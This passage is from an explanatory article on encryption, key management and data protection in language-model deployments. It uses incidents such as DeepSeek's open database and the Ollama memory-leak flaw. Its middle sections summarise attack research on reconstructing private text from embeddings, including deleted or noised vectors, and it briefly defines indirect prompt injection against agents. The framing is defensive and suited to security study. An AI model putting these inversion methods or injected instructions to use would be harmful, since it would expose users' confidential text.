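# Encryption, backup and GPU protection in language model deployments

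## What in a language model deployment needs protecting?

A language model deployment is the set of machines, programs and stored files that an organisation uses to run a large language model for its staff or customers. A few organisations train a model from scratch. Many more download a published one, and some of these fine-tune it, or train it a little further on their own data. All of them hold files that cost money to make, text that people wrote in confidence, and processors that strangers would like to use without paying.

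Encryption makes data useless to anyone without the secret key. Backup keeps a separate copy so that the organisation can restore what it loses. GPU protection keeps unauthorised people and programs off the expensive processors and limits what authorised ones can do there. An organisation needs to know what it has before it can apply these controls, so standards bodies ask for an inventory. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators to keep a full inventory of their assets and the connections between them. In the United States, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the standards institute NIST, gives similar advice. Its inventory, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity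 Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, covers models, keys, agents and data, as well as "their integrations and permissions".

### The basic parts

The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes the weights as a system's core intellectual property. They are stored as ordinary files, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the owner knowing.

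The hardware suitable for running a language model is mostly GPUs, or graphics processors. A GPU does thousands of multiplications at the same time, and running a model is almost entirely multiplication. It has its own fast memory, separate from the computer's main memory. The H100, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, has 80 GB of this memory.

Programs that use a GPU usually run inside a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system, and one physical server can run several for different customers. A container is lighter. It packages a program with everything the program needs, but shares the host's operating system with other containers. For a language model, Modular's *What is LLM inference infrastructure* lists the container image (the template from which a container starts), the model files, the configuration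 and any fine-tuned adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves). Some operators put the weights inside the image, and others load them from storage at start-up. If the weights are inside the image, everyone with permission to download it can also copy the model.

Most organisations rent at least part of their deployment through a cloud account, which handles login and billing. The account's administrators can start, copy, reconfigure or delete anything in it. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to show who it is acting for (an API is an interface through which programs communicate). Unless the service also checks something else, it cannot distinguish the key's owner from a thief who has copied it.

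### What one request leaves behind

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the in-house assistant whether a named customer's policy covers a burst pipe. The model wasn't trained on the policy, so the assistant has to find it. It converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and searches a vector database for passages with similar embeddings. It then puts the best matches and the question into the prompt, the text that the model receives.

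The vector database holds a numerical version, or embedding, of every document that the assistant can search. Embeddings can sometimes be turned back into text, although many operators have assumed they cannot. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained one small model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess, up to five times, by comparing the guess's embedding with the original. With embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. Training took about 62 hours on five GPUs. The prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier, so the figures do not apply to whole medical records. Even so, an operator who would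 restrict access to the documents should also restrict access to their embeddings.

The prompt now goes to the gateway, the entrance to the part of the system that runs models. In the platform that Intel's *Inference Request Flow* describes, an outer gateway ends the encrypted web connection, and the request then passes between internal programs as unencrypted HTTP. In one of the platform's two set-ups, it next reaches LiteLLM, a program that checks the sender's key against a database. The UK Ministry of Justice also uses LiteLLM, and according to its *AI Gateway*, the database behind it holds configuration, keys, records of users and teams, and audit data. A separate secrets store holds the login details for that database.

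LiteLLM then checks for an identical request to the same model within the last 600 seconds. If it finds one, it returns the stored answer in about 0.06 seconds instead of 2. The Ministry of Justice has switched this cache off, so it has one fewer store of answers to protect. If there is no stored answer, a scheduler picks one of the running copies of the model based on queue length and load, and passes the request to the inference server, the program that runs the model.

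During the calculation GPU memory holds the weights and the state of the conversation. For every token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes two sets of numbers, known as keys and values, which have nothing to do with encryption keys. Later tokens refer back to them, so the server keeps them in what engineers call the KV cache. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) works out the size for Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters:

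2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up about 42 GB, more than half the memory of an H100. The processor has to be able to read all of it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that the arithmetic needs direct access to inputs, outputs and weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for models of this size.

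GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but it is scarce, so servers increasingly move the KV cache elsewhere. *Where Should the KV Cache Live?* (2026) describes several systems that spread the cache over GPU memory, main memory and solid-state disks, so that a user can resume a long session without waiting for the model to reread everything. Data from a conversation can then remain after a shutdown, on a disk that nobody expected to hold conversations. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) notes that if the cache moves into main memory controlled by the serving program, users' data can leak unless the cache is encrypted or otherwise isolated.

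As the answer returns to the clerk, LiteLLM sends a trace to a logging program. The trace contains the question, the answer, the time taken, the number of tokens and the name of the model. Intel's sample trace shows a question about the colour of the sky and the answer "Blue." in plain text. The clerk's trace would show a customer's name and mention a burst pipe. The platform's default set-up leaves out LiteLLM and has neither the answer cache nor the traces. Two organisations can therefore run the same model on the same platform and hold very different amounts of their users' text, so an inventory has to start from the configuration in use.

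When the model belongs to an outside provider, copies of prompts also build up in other companies' logs. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore sent nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026, each containing a different fake password, access key or similar bait. He sent each secret to one provider, once, so any later attempt to use it pointed to where it had leaked. Moore found three providers with breaches they had not noticed, and resellers that logged the prompts passing through them.

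A deployment's object storage also needs protecting. This is a cloud service that keeps files of any size in named folders called buckets. Weights, uploaded documents, old logs and backups tend to collect there, and one wrong setting can open a whole bucket to the internet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an exposed bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that more than 144,000 of the files were chat logs, and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access.

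### How large the files are

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At the common precision of 16 bits, or 2 bytes, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. That is too large for a single H100, so the model needs at least two GPUs, but the weights fit easily on a portable disk. The largest models, with a trillion parameters or more, need over a terabyte, according to Modular.

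Training produces much bigger files. A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a state from which it can resume after a crash, and the weights alone do not suffice for that. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, give the usual accounting. The 2-byte weights come with a more precise 4-byte master copy, and the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, keeps two running averages for each parameter, at 4 bytes apiece. Together these make 14 bytes per parameter:

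70 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 980 GB

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, and warns that training can become unstable if it resumes without the optimizer's averages. Some texts, including *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), use 16 bytes per parameter instead. That figure describes memory during training and includes 2 bytes for gradients, the corrections computed at each step. A checkpoint can leave out gradients because the next step computes new ones. Ten full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model take up almost 10 TB, so teams argue about how many to keep.

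### What can be replaced

| Item | Where it lies | Size | If the only copy is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a downloaded open model | Object storage, server disk, GPU memory | 140 GB for 70 billion parameters | Download again |
| Fine-tuned weights | Same places | 140 GB, or far less for an adapter | Train again, if data and settings survive |
| Full training checkpoint | Object storage | 980 GB for 70 billion parameters | Repeat the work since the previous checkpoint |
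| KV cache | GPU memory, sometimes main memory or disk | About 42 GB for 128,000 tokens of Llama-3-70B | Recompute from the conversation |
| Embeddings | Vector database | About 6 GB per million passages, at 1,536 four-byte numbers each | Recompute from the documents |
| Conversations and traces | Log store, object storage | Grows with use | Gone |
| Evaluation records | Object storage or a database | Usually small | Gone |
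| Gateway keys and settings | Gateway database, secrets store | Small | Issue new keys, rebuild settings |

An operator can replace an open model only while its publisher still offers that version, and should check that the new download matches the old file. For this purpose, ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one byte of the file changes. An organisation can recreate fine-tuned weights if it has kept its training data, code and settings, but retraining uses GPU time and will probably produce a slightly different model.

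Evaluation records are easy to overlook because they are small. They document how a specific version of the model performed on specific tests before someone approved it for use. Rerunning the tests shows how the model performs now, possibly on changed software, and is poor evidence of what the organisation knew at the time.

### Three kinds of loss

When the wrong person reads data, the original stays in place and the service keeps running, so the owner may not notice for months. Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app that claims over 50 million users, left hundreds of millions of private messages open to outsiders, including questions about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The OECD's incident register entry, *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), puts the number at over 406 million records from more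 than 18 million users. A backup can't undo a leak, and although an owner can cancel and replace a stolen API key, there is no way to do this for stolen conversations or model weights.

Data can also be destroyed, and recovering it then requires another copy. How recent that copy must be, and how quickly it must be back in service, depends on what an outage costs. Tampering can be grouped with destruction for practical purposes, since altered weights can make a model perform worse or misbehave on chosen inputs, and the remedy is also to restore a copy, in this case one from before the change. Security standards usually treat tampering separately. For example, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which had "AI" in its name until October 2026, aims to protect confidentiality, integrity (freedom from unauthorised change) and availability.

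The remaining loss is computing power. An intruder uses the GPUs, or the paid model behind an API key, and the owner gets the bill and a slower service. Using a language model without permission is called LLMjacking, and mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines without permission is called cryptojacking. Encrypted disks and good backups don't help against either, because the intruder doesn't need to read or damage any files.

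### Thieves, insiders and accidents

Encryption is much better at stopping someone who steals a disk, or buys a discarded one, than someone who steals a password or an API key. The person with the disk has the files but no login, while a stolen credential lets a thief without the hardware get readable data from the system just as the rightful owner would.

A dishonest administrator already has wide permissions as part of the job, so they don't need to steal access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how someone who controls a model owner's cloud administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, find the key that protects them, change the rule on who may use the key, and decrypt the weights. An outsider with the administrator's password can do the same.

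A tenant is one of several customers or teams that share hardware. Tenants are authorised to use the machine, but one may try to read data that another has left in memory, or take more than a fair share of the GPU.

Fire stands for any event that destroys all or a large part of a site. Protection against it depends on the distance between copies. Han and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which a power cut in one rack of servers wipes the memory of all its machines, including the copies they held for each other, and leaves only remote storage. Mistaken deletion is more ordinary. An authorised person deletes the wrong bucket, and any mirror that copies changes automatically deletes its own version moments later.

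The newest item on this list is the software agent, a program in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out, for example by running commands or editing a database. It can make the same mistakes as a careless employee, but faster. An outsider can also steer it by hiding instructions in a document that it will read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In both cases, the agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. ETSI therefore requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and to assess the risk of each. For example, an assistant that answers questions about insurance policies needs permission to read the policies, but not to delete them or access the backups.

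## Which thefts does disk and database encryption stop?

Disk and database encryption is symmetric, so the same secret key turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext and back. Nearly all of it uses the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. AES uses a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits to replace each 16-byte block of data with 16 bytes that look random. Nobody has published a practical way to reverse this without the key.

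But every deployment must decrypt its data to use it, so the protection depends on where decryption happens and who can request it. Disk encryption that unlocks data for every program on a running server keeps out fewer people than an application that decrypts one message for one user.

### How disks use AES

A disk stores data in sectors, usually of 4,096 bytes, so each sector holds 256 AES blocks. If the computer encrypted each block separately with the same key, identical blocks would give identical ciphertext, and a thief could see where the data repeats. Disks avoid this with a method called XTS, which mixes each block with a number that depends on its position. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, name BitLocker, VeraCrypt, Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives among its users. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

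T = E_K2(N) · α^j

C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is a block of plaintext and C is its ciphertext. E is AES encryption, and K1 and K2 are two separate keys. N is the sector number, and j is the block's position within the sector, counting from 0. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 elsewhere. To multiply by α, the program shifts the 128 bits one place to the left and, if a 1 falls off the end, XORs a fixed pattern into the result. It does this once each time it moves to the next block, which is much faster than running AES again to get a new T. To decrypt, the program computes the same T, XORs it with C, runs AES decryption with K1, and XORs the result with T.

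The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so an encrypted sector fits in the original's place but has no room for data that would reveal a change. Every 16-byte string is valid ciphertext for some plaintext, so the computer decrypts an altered block without reporting an error. Dworkin (2010) explains in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* that the designers wanted encryption that didn't lengthen the data, which ruled out methods that attach an authentication tag.

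In a file of model weights, one XTS block holds eight 16-bit weights. If someone with write access to the encrypted disk flips a single bit of that block, all eight weights decrypt to random values, and the model may still load. The attacker can't choose the new values, and according to Dworkin, XTS resists manipulation better than the other approved modes that only hide data. However, an attacker can put back an old copy of a sector, and it will decrypt correctly. RAND recommends encrypting weights at rest to protect their confidentiality and integrity. XTS protects only their confidentiality, so operators also need to follow RAND's separate advice to check weights against hashes or digital signatures.

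An attacker who sees an encrypted disk repeatedly learns more than one who steals it once. The same data at the same position gives the same ciphertext, so comparing copies from two different days shows which blocks have changed. Brož and Sedláček point out that the usual threat model for disk encryption is a stolen device, which gives the attacker one copy of the ciphertext, but that many encrypted disk images are now stored in the cloud, where an attacker may see them more than once.

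Encrypting more data with one key also makes it more likely that two blocks on a disk will be equal after the first XOR with T. An attacker who can rewrite one of those blocks may be able to control what the other decrypts to. For n blocks, Brož and Sedláček estimate the probability of such a match at n²/2^128. Ten full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model contain about 6 × 10^11 blocks, so the probability is roughly one in 10^15. At 256 tebibytes (about 281 TB), it is about one in a trillion. A typical deployment can ignore this risk, but an organisation that follows US federal standards may have to change its software because, in September 2026, NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft that adopts the newest version of the XTS standard and clarifies the limits on data per key.

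### Detecting changes with AES-GCM

Files, messages and database fields can usually grow by a few bytes, so programs can encrypt them with AES-GCM, which detects changes. GCM encrypts a running counter with AES and XORs the result with the plaintext. It then computes an authentication tag, usually 16 bytes long, from the ciphertext and the key. The program that decrypts the data recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the tags differ.

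Without the tag, this kind of encryption would be easier to manipulate than XTS, because flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The characters "0" and "1" differ by one bit in the usual text encoding, so an attacker who knew where a record stored "approved: 0" could change it to "approved: 1" without the key.

The counter starts from an initialization vector (IV), a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. If it does, an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption and get the XOR of the two plaintexts, from which they can often work out both. Repeated IVs also help an attacker forge tags. According to NIST (2023), the security of GCM depends strongly on unrepeated IVs and on tag length. NIST (2024) decided to end support for tags shorter than 96 bits.

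A tag can also cover information that stays readable, such as a record number. If someone with write access to the database then moves an encrypted message from one customer's record to another's, the tag check fails. But if they restore a complete old version of the same record, with its old tag, the check still passes. GCM can encrypt at most about 64 gibibytes (69 GB) as one message, so a program has to split 140 GB of weights into pieces and make sure that nobody has removed or reordered any.

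### How long decryption takes

Current server processors have built-in instructions for AES. *Faster AES-XTS on modern x86_64 CPUs*, a proposed set of changes to the Linux kernel, gives speeds of 10.9 GB per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and 12.2 GB per second on an Intel Sapphire Rapids. At these speeds, the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model take 11.5 to 13 seconds. On a newer AMD server chip, Biggers (2025) measured 35.2 GB per second on a single thread, or about 4 seconds for the same file. A core between these extremes needs about 10 seconds:

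140 GB ÷ 13.9 GB per second ≈ 10 seconds

The speed depends heavily on the software. The slowest routine the kernel developers compared reached only 4.2 GB per second on the same Zen 4 processor, and at that rate the job would take 33 seconds.

These benchmarks use data that is already in memory. A solid-state disk that reads 7 GB per second needs 20 seconds to read the file, and the processor can decrypt one part while the disk reads the next. The server loads and decrypts the weights once, at start-up, and then keeps them in GPU memory. Disk encryption therefore adds nothing to the time each answer takes, so speed is a poor reason to leave weights unencrypted.

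### Four places to encrypt

Full-disk encryption works below the level of files. The operating system or the drive itself encrypts every sector when writing it and decrypts it when reading it. This covers everything on the disk, including temporary files and any part of the KV cache that the inference server has moved there. But once someone has unlocked the disk at start-up, every program with permission to open a file can read it as plaintext. The stated goal of the self-encrypting drive specification that Brož and Sedláček quote is only to protect stored data after the drive has left its owner's control and lost power.

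In object storage, the cloud service encrypts each file when it arrives and decrypts it when someone with permission requests it. If a wrong setting makes a bucket public, the service decrypts the files for anyone who requests them, so this encryption would not protect an open bucket like the one Cybernews found at 302.ai. An operator can add a second check by requiring separate permission to use the encryption key, or can encrypt the files before uploading them.

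With transparent database encryption, the database program encrypts its own files as it writes them and decrypts them as it reads them into memory. It is called "transparent" because the applications that use the database don't need to change. Unlike full-disk encryption, it also protects database files copied from a running server, for example into a badly guarded backup. It has no effect on queries, so anyone who logs in gets readable answers.

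Field encryption happens in the application, before the data reaches the database. In the insurance company's log, the application could encrypt the text of the clerk's question and leave the time, the model name and the number of tokens readable. The database stores the encrypted text without the key, so it can't decrypt the text or search or sort by it. To allow exact matches, the application can store a keyed fingerprint of a value such as the policy number and look for the same fingerprint later, but anyone who reads the database can then see which records share a policy. Field encryption takes the most work of the four, because programmers have to choose the fields and change the application.

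### Six attackers

The table shows what each layer stops on its own when its key is not stored with the data. "Yes" means the layer stops the attacker from reading what it covers. A cloud snapshot is a copy of a virtual disk at one moment, and root access is complete control of a machine's operating system.

| Attacker | Full-disk encryption | Object-storage encryption | Transparent database encryption | Field encryption |
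|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has stolen a drive | Yes: the drive holds only ciphertext | Yes: the provider's drives hold only ciphertext | Yes for database files; other files on the drive are readable | Yes for the chosen fields |
| Has copied a cloud snapshot | Depends: no if the thief's account may also use the key | Depends: if the snapshot is in a bucket, the service decrypts it for any permitted account | Yes: the database files inside the copy are still encrypted | Yes for the chosen fields |
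| Administers the storage | Depends: yes if the server encrypts, no if the storage system does | No if the same person can use the key | Yes: the storage receives only encrypted database files | Yes for the chosen fields |
| Has a stolen database password | No: the disk is unlocked while the server runs | No: the database returns its data without using the bucket's checks | No: the database decrypts for every valid login | Yes: the database has no key to these fields |
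| Finds a database open to the internet | No: the disk is unlocked while the server runs | No: the database returns its data without using the bucket's checks | No: the database decrypts for anyone who connects | Yes for the chosen fields |
| Has root access on a running server | No: the operating system decrypts every file that root opens | No for any bucket that the server can read | No: the key is in the database program's memory | No if the application runs there; yes if only the database does |

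Whether disk encryption stops the theft of a cloud snapshot depends on permissions, because cloud providers usually manage the encryption. A thief who copies a snapshot with a stolen administrator account may be able to attach it to a new machine, and the provider will decrypt it as it would for the owner. If the account can copy snapshots but not use the key, the thief can't read the copy. The same applies to an administrator of a storage system that does its own encryption, so who holds the keys matters as much as which layer is encrypted.

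An intruder with root access can defeat almost everything in the table. A server needs plaintext while it runs, and root can read the memory of any ordinary program on it. Field encryption helps only if the application and its key are on a different machine from the database. Even then, the intruder can delete or replace the encrypted fields.

Full-disk encryption is still worth using everywhere, because it adds little overhead and protects the data on a lost or discarded drive. But five of the six attackers get past it at least some of the time, and three always do. An organisation can't replace or recall leaked conversations, so the extra work of encrypting those fields is often justified.

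### Two leaks that disk encryption would not have prevented

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz looked for computers that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had exposed to the internet. Within minutes, they found a database that required no password, as Fortune (2025) reported. It ran on ClickHouse, a program often used for storing and analysing logs. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January onwards, with chat histories and API keys in plain text. Anyone who connected had full control of the database. Wiz informed DeepSeek, which quickly blocked public access.

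The DeepSeek exposure belongs in the fifth row of the table. Wiz doesn't mention whether DeepSeek had encrypted its disks, but neither disk encryption nor transparent database encryption would have helped, because the running database returned readable text to anyone who queried it. Field encryption would have hidden the chats if the key was kept off the server. Wiz noted that, depending on the configuration, an outsider might also have been able to read files from the server through the database, and those could have included a key file stored there.

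It would not have been an easy fix for DeepSeek, though. Engineers search their logs when something breaks, and they can't search text that the database can't read. A password and a closed network connection would have stopped the outsiders with much less effort. The API keys should not have been in the logs, since nobody needs a working key to diagnose a fault.

The second leak came from memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026) described a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, was rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. A model file records how much data it contains, and older versions of Ollama did not check this figure when converting an uploaded file to a different precision. If the recorded figure was too high, the program read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory and copied what it found into the new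 model file. An outsider could then make the server send that file elsewhere.

The neighbouring memory could hold users' prompts, the operator's instructions to the model and environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. These settings often include passwords and API keys, so leaked memory can also expose the database password or the key that protects encrypted fields elsewhere.

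Ollama's developers fixed the flaw on 25 February, in version 0.17.1. But according to NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, the release notes did not describe the change as a security fix, so many operators had no particular reason to install it. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE published its register entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), on 4 May, nearly ten weeks after the fix.

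Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers on the public internet. Cyera says Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but NewMaxx says it accepts connections only from the same machine until the operator changes a documented setting, which many do. Both say Ollama requires no login. NewMaxx knew of no confirmed attacks as of 10 May, but a victim could easily have missed one because the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in the logs.

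None of the four layers protects against this. The prompts were in memory as plaintext because the model can't compute an answer from ciphertext, and protecting data in use takes special hardware. Cyera recommends installing the fix, blocking access from outside, requiring a login, replacing any secrets that an exposed server held in memory, and limiting the server's outgoing connections. The last measure would have helped even before anyone knew of the flaw, because the stolen data had to leave through an outgoing connection.

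### Rebuilding text from embeddings

Several experiments support the advice to guard embeddings as closely as the documents they represent. According to Elaasar and Lopes, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from their embeddings in their best setting in 2023. Elaasar and Lopes applied the same general method to newer commercial embeddings. From OpenAI embeddings, they exactly recovered nearly half of their short health questions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. From embeddings by the French company Mistral, they recovered 31.6% of the health questions.

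Exact matches understate the leak, because a guess with one wrong word can still reveal what a customer asked. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, reconstructions of ordinary prose averaged above 87 with every embedding model Elaasar and Lopes tried. But they did not count how many names or figures were correct, and a sentence with the wrong name can score well. They also did not test how much the attacking model would have guessed without any embedding.

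These attacks used to need days of training for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion (2025)* introduced a method that needs no such training and works on any embedding model. On emails from the energy company Enron, it exposed sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every model tested. In *ALGEN (2025)*, the attacker trains a text generator on public data, then uses a small leaked sample to learn to convert the victim's embeddings into the attacker's own.

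*Embedding Inference Attack (2026)* compares the known methods and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. A private embedding model therefore gives some protection, but most operators use a published model or a commercial service, which an attacker can use too.

Some operators add random noise to each embedding before storing it. A small amount barely affects search, but it disrupts the usual attack, which compares the embedding of each guess with the target. If the service adds noise to both, the difference between them includes both sets of noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first trains a program to remove noise, using only noisy examples, and then reconstructs the text. This increased the overlap of word sequences between the guess and the original by about 154%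 over the earlier attack. The earlier attack did badly on noisy embeddings, so the new reconstructions may still be poor, but the gain shows that noise that stops one attack may not stop a later one.

### Embeddings that remain after deletion

Deleting a document from an assistant may not delete its embedding from the disk. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, a network that links each vector to its near neighbours. Removing a vector would break paths that searches follow, so the database marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

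In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three systems and tried to delete 500 from each. They read all 500 back from ChromaDB's index file. The index they used in FAISS has no delete function, so all 500 stayed there too. They could not read Weaviate's files, but its disk use grew after the deletion, which suggests that the vectors were still there.

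Researchers recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. To check whether some of these were lucky guesses, they chose 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and still recovered information from nine. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which were full of doctors' shorthand. The attacking model had not learned from text like that, and a better-suited model might recover more.

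An attacker needs only a copy of the index file for this, so embeddings belong in the snapshot and storage-administrator rows of the table. Backups made before or after the deletion contain the same vectors. When Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the vectors and threw away the key at deletion, they recovered none of the personal information, and the operation took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. This protection depends on erasing the key completely, and the team found that deleting it from an ordinary SQLite database left traces of it on the disk.

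### Searching encrypted vectors

Ordinary encryption makes similarity search impossible, because similar embeddings have completely different ciphertexts. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *PRAG (2026)*, the owner encrypts each vector before uploading it. The server sorts the encrypted vectors into groups and builds a search index for each group. The owner decrypts only the groups' centres to decide where to search.

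Searching with encrypted queries is slow. Isozaki and Bratina (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched a collection of a billion vectors this way. Each query took about 6 seconds, and the right answer was among the top ten results 90% of the time. A faster setting took 1.8 seconds but found the right answer only 78% of the time. If the GPU handles one query at a time, the slower setting allows about ten queries a minute, and each search comes before the model starts its answer.

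Their faster search also leaks some information. The server saves time by comparing the query only with vectors in promising groups, and an observer can see which groups it searches. Using only these patterns, Isozaki and Bratina could reconstruct 72% of the map of which groups lie next to each other. Adding fixed decoy groups to each search cut this to about 2%. Choosing new decoys for every search did not work, because an observer could repeat a query and see which groups kept coming back.

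*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2026)*, a review of the field, also identifies computation and communication as the likely bottleneck when the collection is large or many people search at once. For a company assistant, it is usually more practical to encrypt the index on disk and in backups, and decrypt it into the memory of a server that few people can reach. A million passages take about 6 GB, which one processor core can decrypt in under a second.

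## Who holds the encryption keys?

A 32-byte key can protect 140 GB of model weights, so the owner has much less to guard. But anyone who can use the key can read the weights, and losing it has the same effect as deleting the weights. Most cloud deployments keep their keys in a key management service, which creates keys, checks who may use them and logs each use.

### Encrypting a weights file step by step

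Sending 140 GB through a key management service would be slow, so the service encrypts only keys. The file gets its own data key, and the service encrypts that data key with a better guarded master key. Engineers call the whole arrangement envelope encryption, and the encryption of one key with another wrapping. AWS's *Generate data keys*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, describes the usual sequence. For a weights file, it goes like this:

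1. A program asks the service for a data key. The service generates a random one and returns two copies, one readable and one wrapped with the master key.
2. The program encrypts the weights with the readable copy, then erases that copy from memory.
3. It stores the wrapped copy next to the encrypted file. A thief who takes both still needs the service to unwrap the key.
4. When an inference server starts, it sends the wrapped copy to the service. If the server has permission, the service returns the readable key.
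5. The server decrypts the weights, loads them into GPU memory and erases the key again.

AWS doesn't store data keys, so an operator who loses the wrapped copy of a key can't decrypt the file. Every backup of the weights therefore has to include the wrapped key. The program can also attach a label when it requests the key, such as the model's name and version. According to AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, the service later unwraps the key only if the request carries exactly the same label, and it can also return the key in a form that only a server with attested software can open.

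### Who can use the master key

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that keeps encryption keys inside it and uses them there to encrypt and decrypt data. The US standard FIPS 140 sets requirements for such devices. At AWS, master keys exist in readable form only inside these modules. AWS staff can't see them, and customers can't export them, even in encrypted form.

An intruder who takes over an inference server therefore can't copy the master key. But they can ask the service to unwrap data keys as long as the server has permission, because their requests look like the server's own. The operator can withdraw the permission, but the intruder keeps any data keys the service has already unwrapped.

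Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a cloud administrator who could reach the encrypted weights and also change who may use the key to them. Under separation of duties, one person sets the key permissions but can't open the storage bucket, and another runs the storage but can't change the permissions. A top-level administrator of a cloud account can usually do both, so the keys are safer in a second account with different administrators. Customers who let an outside company use their keys can also limit its permissions. OpenAI asks only for permission to encrypt and decrypt, and advises customers to create a new key for this purpose.

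The service's log records when someone unwraps a key, not when someone reads the data. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, the company keeps unwrapped data keys in memory for about an hour, so a customer sees far fewer key requests than messages. A sudden run of requests for old data keys could mean someone is copying the archive, but OpenAI warns that continuing a long conversation also causes extra requests.

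### Replacing a key

Organisations rotate (periodically replace) keys so that a stolen key opens only part of their data. They also do this because a key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data. Even a well-designed program should encrypt no more than 2^32 messages, about 4.3 billion, with one AES-GCM key, because an attacker with enough ciphertext could start to learn something from it.

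Envelope encryption lets an organisation rotate its master key without re-encrypting its data. If it has ten full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with its own data key, it can unwrap the ten keys, which total 320 bytes, and wrap them again with a new master key. Re-encrypting the checkpoints would mean reading 9.8 TB, which takes about 23 minutes at 7 GB per second, and then writing it all back. If the checkpoints were in backups that nobody may change before a set date, the organisation would also have to store the new copies beside the old ones.

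When AWS rotates a master key, it doesn't rewrap the data keys. It keeps every old version of the master key, uses the newest for new data and picks the right version for decryption. Disks and snapshots from before the rotation stay under the old version. This causes no disruption, but AWS points out that it doesn't protect against the use of a stolen data key. In that case the operator has to re-encrypt the data, though the thief can still read any ciphertext they copied earlier. For a cloud disk, re-encrypting means copying its snapshot under a new key, making a disk from the copy, attaching it to a new machine and retiring the old one.

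Scheduled key rotation is less useful than many security checklists imply. In 2024 AWS recommended that customers whose rules don't require it limit it or switch it off. AWS argued that master keys can't leave its hardware security modules, and that the service derives a fresh key for each request, which allows more than 2^50 requests before overuse of a master key becomes a concern. That argument doesn't apply to a key in a configuration file, which an employee or intruder can copy without anyone noticing.

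### Provider, customer or both

When an outside provider stores the data, three arrangements for the encryption keys are common. With a provider-held key, the provider creates the key and uses it as needed. With a customer-managed key, the master key stays in the customer's own key management service, and the provider has permission to use it. With a customer-held key, the provider has no such permission, and the customer's own systems decrypt the data.

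| Arrangement | Who can read the stored data | Whom a court can order to hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | The provider and the customer | Either |
| Customer-managed | The customer, and the provider while it has permission | Either; only the customer once the provider has lost access |
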